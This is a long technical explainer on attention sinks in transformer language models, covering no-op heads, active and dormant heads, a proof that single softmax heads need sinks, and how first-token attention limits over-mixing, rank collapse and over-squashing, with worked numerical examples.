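The head's output has a length of 0.13, while the value vectors of A, B and C have lengths between 2.2 and 3.2. Adding this output to the residual stream changes almost nothing, so Barbero and colleagues call it an approximate no-op. It is only approximate because softmax weights never reach zero, so the output always includes a little of the values of A, B and C.

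The head's output is small because BOS has both a large weight and a small value. If BOS had the value (2, 1), the same weights would give an output of (1.93, 0.98), which has length 2.2. Without BOS, the output would be (0.6, 0.6), nearly seven times as long as in the table.

Trained models meet both conditions. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, even though its residual vector is far longer before normalisation. Guo, Pai and colleagues report the same for Llama 3.1 8B in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) and call it a value-state drain.

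### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues illustrate the no-op with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which they compare to an if-else statement. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to BOS. Of the tokens in their example, BOS has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head makes a big update after an apostrophe and a very small one everywhere else.

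*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) gives this head's raw scores as about 2 for BOS and about 7 for a preceding apostrophe. Suppose that these numbers go straight into the softmax and that each of 20 ordinary tokens scores −3, which is an invented figure. Without an apostrophe, BOS gets

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 20\,e^{-3}} \approx 0.88$$

of the attention. With one, the apostrophe gets 0.99 and BOS less than 0.01. The head doesn't need a separate off switch, since BOS wins whenever nothing scores higher.

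The default is also the more fragile mode. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, each with a logit of −3, the apostrophe would get 0.95 of the attention when present, but BOS would get only 0.13 when the apostrophe is absent. Barbero and colleagues caution that both modes eventually break down as the context grows.

This head is in the first layer, so no earlier feed-forward block can have given BOS a massive activation. BOS must get its matching key and its small value from its embedding alone. Massive activations are therefore one way to build a no-op, but not a necessary one.

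### Heads that learn to do nothing

Clark and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that attention to [SEP] in BERT is a no-op. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, took up the idea to explain why transformers have such extreme activations. They recorded values more than six standard deviations from the mean in two late layers of BERT. Over 97% of them occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas, in a few fixed channels. (They call these values outliers, but in the terms used here they are closer to massive activations, because they occur at particular tokens.)

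The channel with the most outliers belongs to the third attention head. That head often gives nearly all its attention to [SEP] and punctuation, whose value vectors are small. On other inputs it gives some weight to ordinary tokens and so updates only part of the text. A vision transformer showed a similar pattern, with uninformative background patches in place of punctuation.

Bondarenko and colleagues propose that heads learning a no-op cause the outliers during training. To add almost nothing, a head must push its weights on ordinary tokens towards zero, which requires a large gap between its highest score and the rest. Normalisation limits the size of the head's inputs, so the feed-forward block before it has to produce an extreme value to keep the gap large. The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so there is always a gradient towards a larger gap, and the outliers keep growing. This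 proposal concerns why training creates the spikes, so it is compatible with spikes producing sinks in a finished model.

Their account predicts that outliers should shrink if heads can reach zero without an enormous gap. To test this, they trained BERT with a clipped softmax, which stretches each weight $p$ and cuts off the ends:

$$p' = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,p + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\ \zeta \ge 1 .$$

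With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. In the made-up example, that would remove A, B and C. The largest value in the attention outputs fell from an average of 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. With $\zeta = 1.03$ and $\gamma = 0$, weights can reach exactly one but not zero, and the largest value averaged 741. This is good evidence that the outliers come from pushing weights toward zero. But clipping also cuts off the gradient for the clipped weights, so the test doesn't separate the two parts of the explanation.

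The method failed on OPT-125m, a small GPT-style decoder-only model. The model's largest activation fell from 340 to 63, but perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29, and kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate, rose more than tenfold. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. The exception is awkward because OPT is closer than BERT to today's language models.

### Active and dormant heads

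Guo and colleagues call a head dormant on tokens where it attends to the sink and adds little, and active on tokens where it reads from the context. The apostrophe head fits this description. Guo and colleagues used an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy to study how training produces such heads.

Each text in the task starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. The next character is usually sampled based on the current one, using a fixed table of probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But if the current character is a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next one is a copy of the character before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a".

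In a transformer with one layer and one head, the attention head learned to copy after triggers, and the feed-forward block learned to predict what follows ordinary characters. With the head removed, the model still predicted well after ordinary characters but did worse than chance after triggers. With the feed-forward block removed, predictions after ordinary characters fell almost to chance, while copying stayed much better than chance. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else, and BOS had the smallest value vector.

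Guo and colleagues then analysed a simplified model. Take an ordinary character $v$, and let $p_v$ be the correct probabilities for the next one. The feed-forward block already supplies $\log p_v$, so attention can only do harm. If $n_k$ of the $n$ characters so far are character $k$, the model's scores for the next character are

$$\log p_v \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k n_k\,\xi_k\, e_k}{e^{\alpha}+n} .$$

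Here $\alpha$ is the head's score for BOS, $\beta$ is the value vector of BOS, and $\xi_k e_k$ is the value vector of character $k$, which raises the score of $k$ alone. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax's output, so a $\beta$ with all entries equal is harmless.

With such a $\beta$, raising $\alpha$ shrinks the unwanted contribution from the other characters. For large $\alpha$, the gradient is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. Solving $d\alpha/dt = c\,e^{-2\alpha}$ gives $\alpha \approx \tfrac12\log t$, so the sink keeps strengthening, but ever more slowly. If $\alpha$ is large and $\beta$ can change, training removes the uneven part of $\beta$, which makes a random starting vector with 64 entries about eight times shorter. Small values and attention to BOS thus encourage each other, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement.

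The simplified model doesn't need a sink. Its prediction is perfect whenever $e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k n_k\xi_k e_k$ has equal entries, and for any $\alpha$ there is a $\beta$ that achieves this by cancelling the other characters' contribution. Guo and colleagues note this, but report that trained models end up with a large $\alpha$ anyway. The difference probably arises because the analysis assumes that the counts $n_k$ are the same in every text. When the counts vary, no fixed $\beta$ can cancel them all, and a large $\alpha$ is the remaining way to keep the head from affecting the prediction.

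If this account is right, the same head should have a sink only on texts where it isn't useful. Guo and colleagues found a clear case in Llama-2-7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero). The head attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but spreads its attention on computer code from GitHub. When they set its output to zero, the model's loss rose markedly on code and barely changed on Wikipedia. They mention many other heads that depend on context, but they chose this one because it is easy to interpret, so it doesn't show how much of the overall sink rate comes from heads that are useful only on other kinds of text.

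Under mutual reinforcement, sinks should also strengthen as their value vectors shrink during training. Guo and colleagues checked this in saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model. In layer 24, the first token and the full stop together soon received more than 90% of the attention. Their value vectors shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the gap between the first token's score and the others widened. The gap seemed to grow roughly logarithmically, though Guo and colleagues consider this part of the match with the prediction inconclusive.

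A toy transformer trained with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, learned the task without a sink or a value drain. Training a three-layer version with plain gradient descent instead of Adam removed the massive activations but not the sinks, so the no-op evidently depends more on the sink than on the massive activations.

### The sink as a key bias

Gu and colleagues describe the first token as an implicit key bias. Suppose that a head had one extra key $k_*$, the same for every text, with a value of zero. If $s_{ij}$ is token $i$'s score for token $j$ and $s_{i*}$ its score for the extra key, the head's output is

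$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{e^{s_{i*}}+\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} = (1-\alpha_{i*})\sum_j \hat{\alpha}_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $\alpha_{i*}$ is the extra key's share of the attention and $\hat\alpha_{ij}$ are the weights the softmax would give without it. The extra key works like a volume control. It leaves the relative weights of the real tokens alone and turns the whole output down. A first token with a nearly constant key and a tiny value does almost the same.

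In Llama 3 8B, the first token gets a high attention score because its key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, even though it is shorter than their keys.

If the first token is only a substitute for a missing bias, giving every head a real bias should move the sink off that token. Gu and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. In the standard model, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When each head also had a learned key with a value of zero, that figure fell to 0.00%, and 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. Validation loss was practically unchanged, at 3.72 against 3.73. Adding a learned value without a key left 17.53% of heads with a first-token sink.

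They then gave the extra key a fixed value that was not zero, and made it longer.

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

As attending to the extra key became more disruptive, the sink moved back to the first token, whose value the model could still learn to keep small. The fixed value in the table lies along a single channel. When Gu and colleagues spread it evenly over all channels, the extra key again lost its sinks, but only 11.21% of heads moved to the first token when the value had length 20.

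This is the most direct evidence that these models use sinks to put attention where it has no effect, since only the size of the value changed. However, the models are tiny, and the standard one has far fewer sinks than large models do. Four times as many heads had a sink when a harmless key was built in, perhaps because many heads benefit from a weaker output but don't develop a good sink of their own in a short training run.

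The three accounts differ in emphasis more than in substance. All of them imply that setting the sink's value vector to zero should barely hurt a model's performance, because the sink's function is to contribute nothing. The theory that sinks tag tokens implies that this change should do substantial harm. Gu and colleagues found almost no sinks in models with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

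### A proof that a single head needs a sink

The experiments show that training tends to produce sinks in softmax models, but they don't rule out a solution without sinks. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that no such solution exists for one simple kind of task when the model has only one head per layer.

The task imitates a head that is usually dormant. Every text starts with BOS, contains one trigger at a random position $j$, and otherwise consists of ordinary tokens. Three coordinates of the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary. The other coordinates hold random content, except for BOS, which has none. The model must output the average of $x_2$ through $x_j$ at the trigger and zero everywhere else. In a text of four tokens with the trigger third, the correct outputs are $0$, $0$, $\tfrac12(x_2+x_3)$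 and $0$.

The theorem concerns a single softmax head with no feed-forward block, and it measures error by the worst case over all texts and positions. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that every model with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{at every position } i \ne j,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the texts. A nearly perfect model must therefore give nearly all its attention to BOS wherever it should output zero. The proof assumes otherwise and derives a contradiction. Write $V$ for the matrix that turns a token's vector into its contribution to the output.

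1. At position 1 the head can attend only to BOS, and the correct output is zero, so BOS must have a value no longer than $\eta$.
2. Suppose that some other non-trigger position gives a share $\gamma$ of its attention to an ordinary token $z$. The output there must also be nearly zero. By looking at shorter texts with fewer competing tokens, Ran-Milo shows that other values can't be cancelling $z$'s contribution, so $Vz$ itself must be tiny, at most $4\eta/\gamma$.
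3. If this happens often enough, it must happen for two tokens $z$ and $z'$ that are identical except in one content coordinate. The matrix $V$ nearly erases both.
4. Now place each of them just before a trigger $t$. The correct outputs are $\tfrac12(z+t)$ and $\tfrac12(z'+t)$, which differ in that content coordinate. But BOS and the erased token contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of the single vector $Vt$. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, one can pick a coordinate in which multiples of $Vt$ cannot reproduce the difference.

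The argument works because $V$ is the same for every query, so a head can't erase a token's content at ordinary positions and still output it at the trigger. The head can only change where it attends, and BOS is the only token whose content it never has to output. The random content also rules out the cancellation that was possible in Guo and colleagues' simplified model.

The theorem covers any attention whose weights add up to more than some fixed minimum and in which adding a token never increases the weight of another, so it doesn't depend on the exponential function in the softmax. ReLU attention falls outside this class, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly with no attention to BOS. Its attention weights are all zero except at the trigger.

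For models with several layers, the result is much weaker. At least one layer must have a strong sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The proof also leaves out residual connections, which real transformers have.

The restriction to one head matters even more, because two heads in a single layer can solve the task without a sink. At every non-trigger position, both heads spread their attention evenly over the tokens after BOS. The second head's value matrix is the negative of the first's, so their outputs cancel exactly. At the trigger, the second head attends to BOS instead, whose value can be zero, so the combined output is the first head's average. BOS is not a sink here because it gets heavy attention from only one token per text, in one head.

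Trained models don't seem to learn this solution. Ran-Milo trained models on texts of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01. The single-head softmax model gave almost all its attention to BOS at every non-trigger position, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test texts. Sinks also formed in every head of a model with two layers and two heads per layer. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one head with a sink, but some heads had none. Versions with ReLU attention had no sinks. The theorem does not cover layers with several heads, so the multi-head results are better evidence of which solutions training tends to produce than of which solutions are possible.

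Ran-Milo expects the proof to carry over almost unchanged to tasks where a head must retrieve one particular earlier token, as the apostrophe head does, but leaves this to later work. Real heads also have more freedom than the theorem allows, because they can tolerate some noise by default, and other heads or the feed-forward block can correct it. The proof still gives a reason to doubt remedies that only penalise attention to BOS while keeping the softmax, because a head that needs a no-op may form a sink elsewhere.

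The idea of a no-op explains what a sink does for one head at one token, but not why so many heads should be nearly inactive at once, as the 99% sink rate in Llama 3 8B suggests they are. Guo and colleagues' work suggests that heads specialise, with each one active only on certain kinds of text. Barbero and colleagues argue that the inactivity is itself useful, because every active head mixes tokens together and a deep model can have too much mixing.

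## What over-mixing is

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and averages resemble one another more than the vectors that went into them. A deep transformer repeats this averaging dozens of times, over texts of thousands of tokens. If nothing counteracts this, the tokens' representations lose their differences. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. The term covers several failures that earlier papers studied separately, with different definitions and assumptions, so a theorem about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

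### Repeated averaging

Suppose that a text has three tokens and that each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The attention matrix is then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This example leaves out the value matrices, the residual connections and every other part of the layer, so each layer just replaces a token's vector with the average given by its row of $A$. The result below uses invented starting vectors with two channels.

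| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Distance of all tokens from their mean | Distance between last two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.00, 0.33) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.28) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.18) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.94, 0.05) | 0.059 | 0.039 |
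| 10 | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Token 1 never changes, because it can attend only to itself, and the other two converge on it. The distances roughly halve with each layer because the two largest eigenvalues of $A$ are 1 and ½. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to what the tokens have in common, which averaging preserves, and ½ corresponds to the difference between them that shrinks most slowly.

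### Rank collapse

Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the vectors of all $n$ tokens after some layer, and let $\bar{x}$ be their mean. Rank collapse means that

$$\mu(X) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

approaches zero as layers are added. This is the fifth column of the table. The name refers to the end state, since a matrix with identical rows has rank one. It is slightly misleading, as Barbero and colleagues note, because the matrix can keep its full rank at any distance above zero.

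Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that pure attention can collapse much faster than the example. In a real model the attention weights depend on the tokens, so as the tokens become alike, the rows of the attention matrix become alike too. If all the rows were identical, a single layer would make all the tokens identical. Two tokens' attention patterns can differ only through products of two deviations from the mean, one from the query side and one from the key side. The layer then multiplies this small difference in weights by a third deviation, from the values. If $r$ is the distance from the mean (in a slightly different norm from the one above), each layer satisfies

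$$r_{\text{new}} \le c\, r^3,$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the model's weights and the number of heads. With $c = 1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. It forces a collapse only if the tokens start close enough together for $c\,r^2$ to be below one, though Dong and colleagues saw collapse far more widely in their experiments.

Their proof requires every token to attend to every other, which rules out GPT-style models. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, removed this restriction. They showed that collapse follows whenever some token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Under a causal mask the first token reaches every other in one step, and the bound for pure attention after $t$ layers is

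$$\mu(X^{(t)}) \le C\,(1-\epsilon)^t ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number that no permitted attention weight falls below. If tokens can attend only to near neighbours, information needs several layers to cross the text, and the guaranteed rate of collapse is slower.

Wu and colleagues also infer from the bound that focused attention slows collapse, because it makes $\epsilon$ smaller. This may not hold if all the tokens focus on the same one. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 in the example each gave 90% of their attention to token 1. The bound would become weaker, but the distances would shrink about tenfold per layer instead of halving. In a model made only of attention, a sink would therefore speed up rank collapse. Any protection it gives must depend on the rest of the transformer, especially the residual connections.

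### What the rest of the layer changes

With a residual connection, attention adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Dong and colleagues show that, for infinitely many settings of the weights, the tokens then never move closer to their mean, at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so every head adds nothing. They also removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed within a few layers, whether or not they had been trained. Removing a part from a trained model disrupts everything that comes after it, so the results from the trained models are weaker evidence than the theorem.

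Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, found that residual connections aren't enough in very deep models before training. They assume that a model with random weights spreads its attention evenly over the whole text. Each attention block then adds the same vector to every token. This leaves the differences between tokens intact, but on average it doubles the squared length of what they share. If $n$ tokens start out perpendicular and equally long, the formulas in the paper give an average correlation between them after $L$ layers of

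$$\rho_L = \frac{2^L - 1}{2^L - 1 + n}.$$

For 128 tokens this is 0.33 after 6 layers and 0.97 after 12. The tokens end up pointing in nearly the same direction, though they are no closer together than at the start. Noci and colleagues therefore don't contradict Dong and colleagues, who measured distance. Direction may matter more in current models, because pre-normalisation passes only a vector's direction to the next block.

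Such alignment hampers training. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector, so changing the queries or keys does not affect the output, and their gradients are zero. In theory, multiplying the outputs of the blocks by about $1/\sqrt{L}$ keeps the correlation in the example near 0.01 at any depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theory of complete transformers at the start of training, likewise concludes that transformers can avoid rank collapse by scaling block outputs or by using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

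Feed-forward blocks can enlarge the remaining differences between tokens, and in Dong and colleagues' bound this slows the collapse. But a feed-forward block maps identical vectors to identical outputs, so it can't restore a difference that has vanished.

Dong and colleagues argued briefly that normalisation plays no role. Wu and colleagues proved otherwise with a two-token example. The mask is causal, attention is even, and each layer multiplies the averaged row vectors by

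$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and then rescales them to length one. Put the first token at (0, 1), where it stays, and the second at (−0.50, −0.87). Their average is (−0.25, 0.07), which $W_V$ turns into (−0.25, −0.43). Rescaling brings this back to (−0.50, −0.87), so the second token also stays where it was. The value matrix cancels the pull of the first token, and normalisation keeps the second token long enough for the cancellation to work again in the next layer. Without rescaling, the second token would shrink and the first would soon dominate it.

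The example needs specially chosen weights. When the value matrices are rotations or reflections, Wu and colleagues prove that collapse occurs despite normalisation if no two tokens start at an obtuse angle. Their theorems leave out residual connections and feed-forward blocks, so they also ran complete trained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT) on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. The representations kept full rank in every model, but their cosine similarity rose with depth, meaning that they pointed in increasingly similar directions. Mixing may not be the only cause, since outlier features shared by many tokens would also raise cosine similarity.

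### Dispersion

Longer texts increase mixing in a different way, by flattening the attention weights. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this dispersion. Suppose that a head's scores always lie between $m$ and $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the spread. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most $e^M$, and the denominator is at least $n\,e^m$, so

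$$\alpha_{ij} \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

If the spread of the attention scores is fixed, every weight must approach zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows. This applies to every head of a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the scores in each layer have bounds that don't depend on the length of the text. There are only finitely many starting vectors. Averages and sums of bounded vectors are bounded, so attention and residual connections keep the vectors bounded, and feed-forward blocks do too because they are continuous.

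Dispersion thus applies to trained models much more directly than rank collapse does, but the theorem doesn't give the length at which it becomes serious. Veličković and colleagues fed Gemma 7B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the spread in each head. The average was 5.82, and $e^{5.82}$ is about 337, so a head with that spread can give any one token at most about 8% of its attention. The largest spread was 32.74, which is so large that the bound doesn't restrict the head's attention at any practical length.

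The same bound applies to sinks. To keep 80% of a head's attention in a text of 4,000 tokens, a sink needs a spread of at least 9.7, well above the Gemma average.

In a small test, Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the set size. *SEMA* (2025) gives a more general version of the theorem and finds that differential attention, which subtracts one attention matrix from another to cancel noise, also disperses.

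Barbero and colleagues associate rank collapse with depth and the next failure, representational collapse, with context length. However, *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that a longer context also causes rank collapse in attention layers with random weights. The cause is a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix, like the gap between 1 and ½ in the three-token example. This gap also speeds up collapse with depth.

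### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, introduced representational collapse. (This paper predates the one on why models attend to the first token, though Federico Barbero is the first author of both.) Take a text whose last token is repeated, such as a string of digits ending in "11". Representational collapse means that the final-layer distance

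$$\lVert x_n^{(L)} - x_{n-1}^{(L)} \rVert$$

approaches zero as the text before the repeated token grows. Their theorem compares the last token of this text with the last token of the same text without the repetition. Under a causal mask this is the same comparison, because token $n-1$ can't attend to token $n$.

A single head with even attention shows why the distance shrinks. Let $a$ be the vector of the repeated token and $m$ the mean of the $n-2$ vectors before it. The head's outputs for the last two tokens are averages over $n$ and $n-1$ vectors, and they differ by

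$$\frac{n-2}{n(n-1)}\,(a-m) \approx \frac{a-m}{n}.$$

The factor in front is 0.089 for 10 tokens, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so rounding can soon erase a difference this small. If the whole text is one repeated token, $a$ equals $m$ and the difference is exactly zero, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' result for identical tokens.

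The theorem allows for residual connections, feed-forward blocks and normalisation. Residual connections don't separate the last two tokens here because they carry forward the same starting vector for both. If the two tokens were different, the residual stream could keep them apart, and the proof would fail.

The proof also assumes that positional information fades to nothing with distance. The rotations that most current models use to encode position don't clearly satisfy this, since moving a query by one position can change its score even for a distant key. Gemma 7B uses such rotations, but its representations still converged. When it was asked to count a string of ones, after about 50 digits, adding another barely changed the final representation. With random digits the difference shrank more slowly, and in a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the representations well apart.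 If two prompts with different counts have the same representation, the model must give the same answer to both, so it miscounts at least one.

Rank collapse implies representational collapse. If $\mu(X) < \Delta/2$, then every single token is also within $\Delta/2$ of the mean, and by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert x_n - x_{n-1} \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x_n - \bar{x} \rVert + \lVert x_{n-1} - \bar{x} \rVert \;\le\; 2\mu(X) \;<\; \Delta .$$

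The converse fails because the last two tokens can coincide while the others remain far apart. For the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the distance between the last two is zero, but $\mu(X)$ is 1.73. The same could happen in a real model when a long, varied text ends in a repeated word. Representational collapse is therefore the weaker condition, and evidence of it doesn't show that the representations as a whole have collapsed.

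### Over-squashing

A model can also lose information about some tokens more than others. Over-squashing is this uneven loss, and Barbero, Banino and colleagues measure it by the sensitivity

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_n^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert ,$$

which says how much the last token's final representation changes when the input vector of token $i$ changes slightly. They borrowed the idea from the study of graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to pass through a few connections.

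In the three-token example, the sensitivities after $k$ layers are the entries in the last row of $A^k$. After three layers they are 0.79 for the first token, 0.18 for the second and 0.04 for the third. The last token has lost most of its own information because that information survives only if the token attends to itself in every layer, while the first token's information can also arrive through the second. If each token keeps half of its old vector in every layer, a simple stand-in for the residual connection, the figures become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. As layers are added, both versions approach 1 for the first token and 0 for the others. Barbero, Banino and colleagues prove a similar limit for infinitely deep models with the same attention weights in every layer, but they stress that real models can avoid it in many ways.

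Barbero, Banino and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, on strings of ones with a single zero. It was much better at naming the first digit of "01…1" than the last digit of "1…10", where it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. This fits the theory, but language models often retrieve information well from both the beginning and the end of a text. To explain this, the researchers add that models learn during training to favour recent tokens. The theory can then account for an advantage at either end, so the Gemini result is only modest support for it.

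Depth and context length both contribute to over-squashing because each adds paths through which an early token can influence the last one. The strength of each path depends on the attention weights along it, and a sink changes those weights throughout the model.

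## How attention to the first token limits mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that transformers learn attention sinks as a defence against over-mixing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so only attention can mix them.
2. Mixing builds up with depth and with the length of the text, and too much of it makes the tokens' representations nearly alike.
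3. A model with many layers and long texts must therefore limit how strongly each token affects the others.
4. The strength of that effect depends on the attention weights along every route from one token to another.
5. Attention that goes to the first token is lost to those routes, so a sink weakens all of them at once.

Smaller block outputs would also limit mixing, so the need to limit it does not by itself explain attention sinks. The over-mixing account relies mostly on a theorem that links attention to sensitivity.

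### The sensitivity bound

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing with the same sensitivity that defines over-squashing, but they take it between any two tokens $i \le j$ rather than only for the last token. The concern here is that sensitivity is too high, rather than too low as in over-squashing. The two concerns are compatible if a model should keep each token's own content while taking in only a limited amount from other tokens.

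The theorem bounds the sensitivity by a sum over paths:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{i\le k_1\le\cdots\le k_{L-1}\le j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ab} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ab} + \delta_{ab}.$$

A path is the sequence of positions that hold the information from token $i$ after each layer, starting with $k_1$ after the first layer and $k_2$ after the second, and ending at $j$. The causal mask allows the information only to stay at its current position or move to a later one. Each step contributes the attention weight between its two positions, summed over heads. The term $\delta_{ab}$, which is 1 if $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, represents the residual connection. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a difference between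 its inputs.

(The published theorem has $\delta_{ab}/H$ in place of $\delta_{ab}$. In the proof that fraction sits inside the sum over $H$ heads, which gives $\delta_{ab}$ in total. The two versions agree for a single head.)

The proof starts from the chain rule, which turns the derivative across $L$ layers into a sum over paths, each a product of one-layer derivatives. For a single layer, Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. A change in token $i$ then reaches token $j$ through head $h$ multiplied by $\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$ and by the head's value and output matrices. If $i=j$, the residual connection also carries the change forward unaltered. The feed-forward block handles each token separately, so it can stretch the change but not spread it. If $\sigma$ is the most that this block can stretch a difference and $w$ bounds the size of the heads' matrices, the one-layer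 derivative is at most

$$(1+\sigma)\Big(w\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(h)} + \delta_{ij}\Big) \;\le\; C\,\bar\alpha_{ji}, \qquad C = (1+\sigma)\max(w,1).$$

Multiplying these bounds along each path and adding up the paths gives the theorem. Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a version for one head in 2024, and this one extends it to multiple heads.

The number of paths from token $i$ to token $j$ through $L$ layers is $\binom{j-i+L-1}{L-1}$. In a 32-layer model, the last token has one path to itself, while a token 100 positions earlier has about $10^{30}$ paths to it. Most of those paths have negligible weight, so their number alone is a poor measure of influence.

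### Four tokens and two layers

Take four tokens and two layers with one head each, and let both layers have the same attention weights. In one version, every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. In the other, every token after the first gives 0.8 to token 1 and divides the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other tokens it can see, including itself. Adding the residual term gives the matrices of $\bar\alpha$:

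$$\text{even: } \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac32&0&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac43&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&\tfrac54 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{sink: } \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&0\\ 0.8&1.2&0&0\\ 0.8&0.1&1.1&0\\ 0.8&0.067&0.067&1.067 \end{pmatrix}$$

Information from token 2 can reach token 4 along three paths.

| Path | Even attention | With a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 2 → 4 | 3/2 × 1/4 = 0.375 | 1.2 × 0.067 = 0.080 |
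| 2 → 3 → 4 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.083 | 0.1 × 0.067 = 0.007 |
| 2 → 4 → 4 | 1/4 × 5/4 = 0.313 | 0.067 × 1.067 = 0.071 |
| **Sum** | **0.771** | **0.158** |

The sink cuts the path sum to about a fifth. The path through token 3, which has two attention steps where the others have one, shrinks by the largest proportion.

This holds more generally, as a short calculation from the formula shows. Let each token after the first give a share $s$ of its attention to token 1, and let $B$ be the matrix of how it divides the rest among the others. For one head with the same weights in every layer, the path sum between two later tokens is

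$$\big[(I+(1-s)B)^L\big]_{ji} = \sum_{m=0}^{L}\binom{L}{m}(1-s)^m\,(B^m)_{ji},$$

where $m$ counts the layers in which the information travels by attention and not by the residual connection. Influence between different tokens needs at least one such step, so it falls at least in proportion to $1-s$. Influence that needs several steps falls faster. At $s=1$, only each token's effect on itself remains.

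### Why the first position

The causal mask makes the first token a suitable sink. Every later token can attend to it, and because it attends only to itself, it has no information from the rest of the text to pass on.

A sink at token 3 would have neither property. Suppose tokens 3 and 4 each gave 0.8 of their attention to token 3 and split the rest evenly, while token 2 spread its attention evenly. The path from token 2 through token 3 to token 4 would weigh 0.080 instead of 0.007, because the sink would relay information from token 2. The path sum would be 0.251, which is lower than with even attention but well above the 0.158 with a first-token sink.

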